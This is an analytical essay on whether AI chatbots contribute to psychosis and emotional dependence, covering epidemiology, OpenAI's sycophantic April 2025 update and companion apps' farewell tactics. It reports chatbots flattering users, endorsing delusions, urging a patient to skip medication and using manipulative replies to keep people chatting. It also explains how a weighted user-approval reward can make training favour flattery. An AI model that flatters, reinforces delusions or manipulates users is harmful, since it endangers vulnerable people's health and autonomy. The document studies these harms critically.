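Østergaard could make his prediction with only a ChatGPT account and his knowledge of delusions, but a case report requires a patient who reaches hospital, tells someone about the chatbot, recovers enough to consent, and ideally shares the chat log. Publication can be fairly quick after that. The San Francisco patient's second episode came after GPT-5's release in August 2025, and her case was published by the end of the year. The Danish man's case took more than a year to be published, and for about the first six months nobody treating him understood ChatGPT's role.

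Psychiatrists also had little immediate need to work out where a delusion had come from. They could give antipsychotics and restore sleep without knowing, and most of these patients improved. Eight of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, which leaves the cause open. No single clinician saw many cases, either. The Danish records contain 11 patients with delusions in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, spread across the psychiatric services for 1.4 million people.

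A search of the records could have identified those patients as a group earlier. Østergaard's group had already searched records to study how the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine affected patients, so it could have done the same for chatbots soon after his editorial. The first results appeared as a preprint in November 2025, 27 months after the editorial went online. An earlier search would probably have found few cases, perhaps only as many as the four at Vanderbilt from before May 2024. Four cases would have been too few to establish a pattern, but a good reason to start asking patients about chatbots in 2024.

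## Base rates of psychosis and the problem of attribution

Determining whether chatbots contributed to those patients' psychosis would have been harder than finding the patients in 2024, because some chatbot users become psychotic for unrelated reasons. The rate at which this happens is the base rate, and researchers can only measure a chatbot's effect by comparison with it.

### How many users would fall ill anyway

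*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95 per cent confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues* (Moreno-Küstner, Martín and Pastor, 2018) reported a median lifetime prevalence, the share of people who have ever had such a disorder, of 7.49 per 1,000, or about one person in 134. The median for people ill at some point in a given year was 4.03 per 1,000.

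ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Futurism. At the average incidence, about 213,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder within a year even if chatbots had no effect, or about 4,100 a week. About 3.2 million would have a psychotic disorder at some point in the year, most of whom already had it when the year began. The 560,000 users a week implied by OpenAI's 0.07 per cent fall between the number of new cases and the total number of people ill, so that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether ChatGPT adds any cases.

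The estimate of 213,000 cases assumes that all users are between 18 and 64 and have the same risk as the people studied. Neither assumption is quite true. In one study of six countries, incidence was 44.2 per 100,000 at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64. If every user had the risk of the 18-to-24 group, the expected number would be about 354,000.

Rates vary even more by country. The estimates that Jongsma and colleagues pooled run from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in an American study, which would mean between 50,000 and 720,000 new cases among ChatGPT's users. Nearly four-fifths of the studies they reviewed came from Europe. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* (Bastien, Ding and colleagues, 2022) found usable studies from only ten such countries, with rates from 10.0 in Brazil to 42.0 in India. Some of this variation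 comes from how researchers count cases, since studies based on population registers tend to report higher rates than studies of people arriving at a clinic. "Over 200,000" is therefore a reasonable central guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Many of these people will have used a chatbot shortly before they fell ill simply because chatbot use is common. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental-health advice, and those are peak years for the onset of psychosis. Even if the advice had no effect, a psychiatrist who asked every new patient of that age would find that roughly one in five had sought it.

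### Why a real increase could go unseen

A region with about a million adults under 65 might have 270 new cases of psychotic disorder a year. If cases arise independently, the yearly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16, the square root of 270. If chatbots raised the expected number by 5 per cent, to 283.5, the extra 13 or 14 cases would be less than one standard deviation, so nobody would notice them in that year's total. The same 5 per cent increase among ChatGPT's users would mean more than 10,000 additional people a year.

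Pooling years or regions helps, because the extra cases grow in proportion to the number of years while the random variation grows only with its square root. A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, needs n years of data before chatbots and n years after, where

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (270 + 283.5) / 13.5² ≈ 24

One region would need 24 years of data before and 24 years after. Twenty-four regions of that size, or one country with 24 million adults under 65, would need one year on each side. If the old rate were known exactly, one region would need 12 years of new data. Even then, with only one year of new data, the increase would have to be about 17 per cent to be detectable.

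Fewer years of data are needed if the researcher studies only the age group in which the extra cases occur. If all the extra cases were among people aged 18 to 24, and that group normally supplied 70 of the 270 (an invented but plausible share), about seven years on each side would be enough. But the researcher has to choose the age group before seeing the data, because someone who tries ten groups and reports the most striking one will often find an increase that is due only to chance.

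The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes, but rates of psychosis were already changing. 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) summarises an Ontario study in which incidence rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000 at ages 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023, and fell at ages 21 to 50. The rise among the young averages 1.8 per cent a year, so three years of it would look like a 5 per cent chatbot effect. Most of the rise can't be due to chatbots, because it was already large among people who had turned 20 by 2014. The University of Ottawa reports that 74.1 per cent more of those born between 1990 and 1994 had a diagnosis by that age than of those born between 1975 and 1979. The cause is unknown, but Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026) quotes one of the researchers calling substance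 use a leading possibility, and better access to assessment may also explain some of the rise.

An interrupted time series could project the old trend forward and test whether cases after ChatGPT's release exceed it. The Ontario data end too early for that, since they include only about a year of ChatGPT and none of the period after GPT-4o. The years just before the release are also a poor baseline because they include the pandemic. *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on the treated incidence* (Quattrone, Spinazzola and colleagues, 2023) lists stress, isolation, drug use and possibly the infection itself as reasons the pandemic might have changed the rate of first episodes.

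The hospital searches in Denmark and Tennessee can't replace such a study, because they count notes that mention chatbots rather than new cases of psychosis. A flat number of new cases would rule out only a large effect.

### Four claims about cause

People who say that a chatbot "caused" someone's psychosis may mean any of four things, which differ in what would have happened without the chatbot.

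| Claim | Without the chatbot, the person would have | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It supplied the content | Had a delusion about something else | A dated log in which the chatbot introduces the idea before the user does |
| It worsened the delusion | Been less ill, or ill for a shorter time | Repeated ratings of symptoms, compared with similar patients who used it less or differently |
| It brought the illness forward | Fallen ill later | Long follow-up showing earlier onset among users but the same lifetime risk |
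| It caused the illness | Stayed well | Long follow-up showing a higher lifetime risk among users whose earlier risk was the same |

A single transcript can show that a chatbot supplied content. In the San Francisco case, ChatGPT added to an idea the patient already had, while in other logs the chatbot introduced the idea.

Worsening is harder to show because psychotic symptoms often get worse on their own. The clearest evidence comes from cases with an identifiable step between chatbot use and the worsening. The young man who called his chatbot Noah skipped doses of his antipsychotic after it encouraged him to, and missed doses are a well-known cause of continued illness. The relevant base rate is the 3.2 million users with a current disorder. Even a small effect on that group could harm many people without changing the incidence figures, which count only new cases.

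A case report can't show whether a chatbot caused a psychotic illness or only made it start earlier, because either way a person who seemed well uses a chatbot heavily and becomes psychotic. The head of psychiatry at Michigan Medicine notes that psychosis can often start after a triggering event, such as a breakup or taking a strong drug for the first time, in someone with an underlying vulnerability. If a chatbot can be such a trigger, some of these patients might otherwise have had their first episode later, after another trigger such as a breakup, and others might never have had one.

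In population data, however, earlier onset would look different from new illness. Suppose chatbots made one in ten cases begin six months early in the region with 270 cases a year. The first year would gain 13 or 14 cases from the second. The second year would lose those cases but gain as many from the third, so its total would return to 270. An effect on timing alone would therefore raise the count slightly for only one year, even though patients would continue to fall ill six months early. If chatbots caused new illness, the extra cases would appear every year and lifetime prevalence would slowly rise.

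Records like Vanderbilt's can't show whether a patient whose symptoms were apparently brought on by a chatbot would have fallen ill later anyway or stayed well. Vanderbilt had three such patients.

In rare cases, a doctor can establish the cause of psychosis without statistics. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history who took sodium bromide as a salt substitute because of misinformation from a chatbot. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. The causation is about as clear as it can be, but his symptoms came from a poison rather than from a long conversation about his beliefs.

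The rest of that review is weaker. It describes its material as 35 clinical cases, but they are 35 publications, including opinion articles, a survey of students and a review of media reports. They also include the reports on the San Francisco patient, the 19 chat logs and the 38 Danish patients. The review repeatedly finds earlier illness, drugs, lost sleep and long sessions, and these factors are still important because the first three can produce psychosis without a chatbot. But someone may fall ill only because of both an inherited vulnerability and a month of sleepless nights with a flattering chatbot, in which case removing either would have prevented the episode.

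These differences affect how long detection should have taken. Anyone with the transcripts could have shown within weeks that chatbots were supplying and endorsing delusional ideas. Proving that chatbots cause lifelong illness in people who would have stayed well will probably take decades, so a company that waits for that proof before acting is choosing a very long detection lag.

### Radio, television and the internet

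Sceptics reply that people have always had delusions and that only the theme changes. Considerable historical evidence supports them. In 1810 the English apothecary John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues trace such beliefs through two centuries of technology in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026). In Slovenian records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after the arrival of radio and television. Records from an American hospital show patients incorporating the telephone, radio, radar and television into their delusions over the twentieth century.

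In a recent study at an American clinic, 104 of 201 patients with delusions had one involving technology. The odds of having such a delusion rose by about 15 per cent a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate they would triple over eight years, but the confidence interval also includes an eight-year increase of less than a tenth.

If only the theme of delusions changes, a larger share of patients should have technological delusions while the number of patients stays the same. These studies can confirm only the change in share, because they looked at people who were already ill. A better clue is that some patients had delusions about the internet without ever having used it, so the idea must have reached them through the culture. *The global burden of schizophrenia* estimates that the worldwide incidence of schizophrenia declined between 1990 and 2021, as the internet spread. That is hard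 to reconcile with a large effect of the internet on schizophrenia, but it doesn't rule out a small one, and the estimate doesn't cover other psychoses.

Bokhari and colleagues admit that the theory could be circular, since any new technology in a delusion can count as confirmation. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict which themes will appear and disappear.

The main objection is that a radio does not reply to its listener. A man who thinks the newsreader is sending him messages has to find them himself in a programme made for everyone. If he tells a chatbot about the messages, it may explain what they mean, suggest who sent them and ask what he plans to do. Bokhari and colleagues accept that a chatbot may in some cases help shape the story of a delusion as well as provide its vocabulary.

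Responding to a delusion can also help. In a case from 2005, a therapist and a patient used the internet together to test a delusion about the internet, and the evidence they found went against it. So the way a chatbot responds, which researchers can measure from transcripts, matters more than the fact that it responds.

The sceptics are probably right about delusions whose subject is AI. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had such delusions but no recorded chatbot use fit the old pattern of delusions about new technology well. The sceptics' case is much weaker when chat logs record a chatbot adding to a delusion day after day, because neither Matthews's air loom nor a television set ever did that.

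### Whether early illness drives heavy use

Psychosis often begins with months of milder symptoms, such as suspicion, odd ideas and withdrawal from friends, and someone in that state might well turn to a chatbot. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. Respondents completed a 21-item questionnaire about early symptoms and how distressing they were, and a distress score of 20 or more counted as elevated risk. Of the 952 people in the final sample, 846 had used generative AI.

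| Among people who had used generative AI | Low risk (605) | Elevated risk (241) |
|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Start six or more conversations a day | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Typically spend over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Regard it as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| Regard it as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% |
| Say it gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 3.1% | 17.0% |

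The paper's abstract lists sessions of more than 30 minutes among the differences between the groups, but its results show no significant difference in session length. The survey therefore links risk to frequent use, not to long sessions. It could hardly have identified the very long conversations in the court cases, because sessions of 31 minutes and ten hours fell into the same answer category.

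Because the survey asked everyone only once, it can't show whether frequent AI use or elevated risk came first, but it does show how badly a simple comparison could mislead. Of the people who used AI several times a day, 47 per cent were at elevated risk, against 26 per cent of the others. If people at elevated risk developed psychosis at five times the usual rate (an invented figure) and chatbots had no effect on psychosis, the frequent users would still have about 42 per cent more psychosis than the others. That false effect is eight times the size of the real one in the regional example.

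To avoid this error, researchers would have to measure people's symptoms before their chatbot use increased, follow them for years, and compare heavy and light users who started with the same symptoms. Device records would measure use better than people's own estimates. Even then, causation could run both ways. Early suspicion might lead someone to use a chatbot, which then makes the suspicion worse. Several of the transcripts seem to show roughly this pattern.

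The questionnaire is a screening tool, not a diagnostic one. It put 28 per cent of the sample at elevated risk, more than 600 times the share of people that age who would develop a psychotic disorder in a year at the European and Brazilian rate. The survey's questions about delusion-like experiences have a similar problem. Thirty-one per cent of the elevated-risk group, and 15 per cent of the others, agreed that AI systems are at their core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, but many people without delusions hold that opinion. The answers therefore do not support a claim that millions of young Americans have AI delusions.

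In 2025 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, asked his readers about people they knew. This kind of survey can find cases that no hospital has recorded, and it covers far more people than answer it, but the result depends on guesses about how many people each reader knows well enough to notice a case. If 1,000 readers each know 100 people that well and report ten cases between them, the rate is one person in 10,000. If they each know 200, the rate is half that. If only five of the 1,000 readers mistake a friend's enthusiasm for a delusion, half of the reported cases are wrong.

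Alexander's readers are also unlikely to have typical friends, two of them may report the same person, and none of them can say whether a person they report would have fallen ill anyway. Such an estimate may give a rough idea of how many people seem to have chatbot-associated delusions, but subtracting it from the incidence of psychosis wouldn't show how many cases chatbots caused.

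## What developers measured and what they were rewarded for

Developers stored the conversations, so they did not have to guess from what readers remembered about their friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, to find out what it had looked for in those conversations. OpenAI's own posts mostly match the employees' accounts of what happened, but match less closely on how clear the warnings were.

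### What OpenAI knew by March 2025

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional dependence in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Replika's maker was then using OpenAI's language model, and many Replika users had fallen in love with their companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content", but the rule did not address emotional dependence. Krueger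 told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

In 2024, people testing a new voice mode told ChatGPT "I'll miss you" when the tests ended. That autumn, OpenAI ran its first study of users' emotional well-being, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The voice made no difference to outcomes, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. It was still a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof that the product was helping.

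The record on delusions starts later, in March 2025, when Sam Altman forwarded the strange emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar". But OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and nobody was yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. The team's searches were designed to catch people misusing ChatGPT, so they would have missed a man who thought he had overturned physics, because he was breaking no rule.

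### The April 2025 update

OpenAI was by then preparing another update to GPT-4o. In one stage of training, the company has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

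A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight given to users' ratings. A user asks about a bad business idea. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9 (all four scores are invented). If w is 0.3, the candid reply wins by 0.65 to 0.55. If w is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by the same margin. Training would begin to favour flattery as soon as w passed 0.4, although neither signal had changed.

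Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving small groups of users different versions and comparing their reactions. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

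The objections came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tried out new versions by hand in what the company called a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and flattered users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers found the model slightly off, but says that they were more concerned with tone and style and that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. By either account, OpenAI released HH despite experienced testers' doubts because the users in the trial had liked it.

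OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted five days. Users detected the flattery this fast because, unlike a delusional spiral, it showed in a single reply, which anyone could screenshot and post.

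In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI said that it had lacked a test for sycophancy and should have listened to its testers. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good.

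Withdrawing HH fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced responses", but that version, GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman himself had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Eugene Torres's and Allan Brooks's spirals both began in May, after HH had been withdrawn. GG doesn't explain everything either, since it was probably released too late to prompt the first emails.

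Counting distressed users in the A/B tests would not have helped much, because such users are rare. Suppose each version had gone to 100,000 people for a week, and 0.07 per cent of those on the old version had shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI later published. That is 70 people. If the new version raised the number by a tenth, to 77, the difference could easily be due to chance, because its standard deviation is about 12. Among 500 million users, the same rise would be 35,000 people a week, and the standard deviation would be less than 1,000. Other things also change from week to week, so a real comparison would be less clear. But OpenAI had a far better chance of detecting such an effect after launch than before it, if it was counting these users.

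### The first counts

In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues about his team's work on vulnerable users. On 4 August the company said publicly that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. After GPT-5 came out that month, Heidecke's team analysed a sample of conversations. OpenAI published the results on 27 October, about seven months after the emails to Altman.

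| Sign that OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (also counting implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

At 800 million users a week, the second and third rows each come to 1.2 million people. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. Bloomberg Businessweek's *El lado oscuro de los chatbots de IA* (2026) reports that Altman had earlier told journalists over dinner that fewer than 1 per cent of weekly users had an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The published figure is consistent with that, but an upper limit of several million people is a very imprecise estimate.

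The classifiers behind these counts flag some people who are fine and miss some who are not. If both error rates are known, the true share of users is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.07 per cent of users, catches 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of everyone else. The true share is then about 0.025 per cent, or 200,000 people. If it flags the same share of users but catches half of real cases and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else, the true share is 0.12 per cent, or 960,000 people. OpenAI published neither error rate and did not say whether it had corrected for them. It reported that its clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's replies, so their agreement is weak evidence of how accurately the system identified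 users.

The first row may also leave out many people with chatbot-reinforced delusions. OpenAI classed isolated delusions as a less severe signal and began with psychosis and mania, so someone like Brooks, with one false belief and no other symptoms, might not be counted in the 0.07 per cent. The weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how long people keep showing signs. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if different people did each week.

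The counts include signs of illness whatever their cause, so estimating harm would require knowing at least how often ChatGPT replied badly to these people. OpenAI said that its latest update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in mental-health conversations and by about 80 per cent in conversations about emotional reliance. It did not say how common such replies had been in ordinary use, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 560,000 people received one.

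OpenAI does not appear to have updated these counts. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by June 2026, and blames the big companies' "intentional opacity" for much of what is still unknown.

The main newer count comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, one in 1,200 showed severe attachment, and one in 2,500 showed severe reliance or dependency. The first rate, 0.077 per cent, is close to OpenAI's 0.07 per cent only by coincidence, because Anthropic counted conversations that might mislead someone and OpenAI counted people who might be ill.

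Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so it also looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in these conversations, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the model, the users, or the kind of people who leave ratings.

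### Why a spiral looks like loyalty

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, said this was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI says it does not try to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. It also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. On 4 August, the day of that post, Turley announced that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March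 (message reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Time spent and return visits are different measures. Brooks's 300 hours in three weeks come to about 14 hours a day, but a count of daily users includes him once a day, the same as someone who asks for a recipe every morning. OpenAI therefore gained nothing on this measure from his extra 13 hours or so. But both would also look like satisfied customers in the count. If Brooks had gone to hospital and stopped using ChatGPT, the count would have dropped by one user out of hundreds of millions.

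Message counts don't separate healthy use from harmful use either. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged about 20,600 messages each with their chatbots. They were ideal users by most commercial measures, yet Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* reports that nearly half of the messages contained delusional ideas. Many of the heaviest users are presumably programmers, so hours of use could serve as a warning sign if someone also checked what those users were talking about. In August 2025, OpenAI began prompting users to take breaks during long sessions, so by then it was at least acting on session length.

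Users' ratings are an especially poor way to detect delusions. Anthropic found that people who appeared to have sent messages Claude had scripted for them, or acted on its moral verdicts, rated those conversations worse than average. Some wrote that they regretted it instantly. People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations favourably, so a developer who relies on negative ratings may never learn of a delusion. Training a model to predict which replies are better doesn't fully solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes preferred replies with more potential to mislead.

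In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its counts, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. Although OpenAI by then knew roughly how many people showed signs of trouble, one goal in the attached memo was to raise the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

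### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps depend even more directly on keeping people in conversation, because they earn money from subscriptions, extra features and in some cases advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers held 200 conversations on each of six apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

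Manipulative replies followed 59 per cent of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which sells no extras and presents itself as a wellness companion, produced none. The paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", which is misleading because a language model wrote most of the user's messages and the 37 per cent covers only the 1,000 farewells from the first five apps.

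The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye. The chatbot sent back either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

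| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something more to tell | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
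| Says it exists only for the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The hint raised the number of further messages about sixteenfold by these averages (the paper reports up to 14 times), mainly because almost nobody continued after a neutral goodbye. The hint kept people about 80 seconds longer, and they stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. Some other replies provoked angry answers. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite to the machine. In a third experiment, the hint was equally effective after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation.

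Eighty seconds falls far short of emotional dependence, and the researchers didn't track whether these people came back. The study also can't show where the manipulation came from. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms "actively exploit" the farewell, but a company trying to maximise engagement would surely use the hint most often, and the apps more often used a complaint that worked much less well. Some of the clinginess may come from the characters themselves, or from the fiction and romantic dialogue in language models' training data. The companies could still have found the manipulation with a few hundred test conversations, as the researchers did, and the results from Flourish suggest that it is avoidable.

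### What a company stands to lose

A company whose chatbot harms people can lose users, face lawsuits and damage its reputation, which should give it a reason to look for harm. The farewell study supports this only in part. People said they would abandon an app whose messages pleaded with them or described grabbing them, but the hint, which kept them longest, did not make them more inclined to quit. Companies seem to lose users over manipulation that users notice. A user who is pleased with a delusion does not recognize it as one, so the company loses little until a family, reporter or lawyer steps in.

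Legal penalties can be large, but they come late. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times, and Fortune (2026) reports that it ordered the company to pay $375 million. The case was about child safety on Meta's platforms in general, but it also made documents about chatbots public. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned could have sexual interactions. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, quoted in Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that colleagues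 had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that the AI product's managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

Meta says that the state cherry-picked these documents, and that they show Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. None of the published extracts mentions delusions, and they touch on dependence only indirectly, if at all. But they show that safety staff at a large developer identified a risk before any scandal and lost the argument to the chief executive.

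### Intent, neglect or an unasked question

Raine's parents accuse OpenAI of intentionally designing ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida's suit alleges that the company put product and revenue before safety and squeezed months of testing GPT-4o into one week, with Altman overruling staff who wanted more time. If true, this is damning about the company's priorities. The shortened testing may have mattered less for these two harms, because the team was looking for catastrophic risks such as help with weapons, and more time on those tests would not have revealed that the model flattered people.

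No document made public so far shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to become deluded or chose to ignore a known number of cases. OpenAI did want people to come back, as does any company that sells subscriptions. It also withdrew HH within days, replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model although some users complained that it was cold, and published its counts when no law required it to. It would probably not have disclosed the figure of 560,000 people a week if it had been trying to conceal the problem.

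The evidence is consistent with OpenAI not having asked, before March 2025, whether chatbots could reinforce delusions. The company had no search or launch test that would have found such delusions, and its staff's earlier worries had been about attachment and suicide. This only partly excuses OpenAI, because Østergaard had raised the question in print in 2023.

The slow detection of emotional dependence is better described as neglect. OpenAI's own staff raised the issue in 2020, and the company responded by parting ways with one customer and banning adult content. It did not study its own users' attachment until 2024, and it published no count until October 2025, about five years after the first internal debate. Neglect also describes the spring of 2025, when OpenAI had the emails, its testers' objections and a study linking heavy use to worse outcomes, but still went back to a version that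 its chief executive thought too sycophantic. Some of the following months went into difficult work, such as defining the signs and consulting clinicians. The lawsuits may yet reveal what OpenAI's managers were told between March and August, and whether anyone gave them a rough count.

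## Privacy protections and delayed discovery

Even a rough count of cases requires a program, and at some point a person, to read users' private conversations. Developers restrict who may read these conversations and how long they are kept. Those restrictions hid some of the evidence of delusions and dependence, but they explain less of the delay up to 2025 than one might expect.

### Who can read a conversation, and for how long

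In August 2025 OpenAI said that when its systems detected a user planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, they could refer the case to the police. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases. A man who believed he had overturned physics, but had no plan to harm others, would not have triggered this review. Anthropic's rules are similar. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) states that a small number of employees can open conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the company's usage policy or auditing its safety systems.

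OpenAI keeps a saved ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, which can be years later, and then normally erases it within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It makes exceptions for security, legal duties and chats it has already separated from the user's identity. A temporary chat is never saved to the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Temporary chats can use ChatGPT's existing memories of the user but can't add to them, according to *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. A belief already stored in memory can therefore influence a conversation that may no longer exist a month later.

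Anthropic also erases deleted chats from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?* In 2025 it extended retention to five years for users who let it train models on their conversations. Other companies can build products on Claude, and Anthropic usually keeps that traffic for up to 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?* Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which Anthropic does not store the conversations. A companion app with such a contract may keep the whole conversation itself, but Anthropic can't review it later.

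Ordinary encryption does not hide messages from the developer, because the model needs the decrypted text to answer them. If the user's device held the only key, the company would have to run the model inside sealed hardware that its staff could not inspect. When a model runs on the user's own computer, the developer never receives the messages, so only the user has a log to search.

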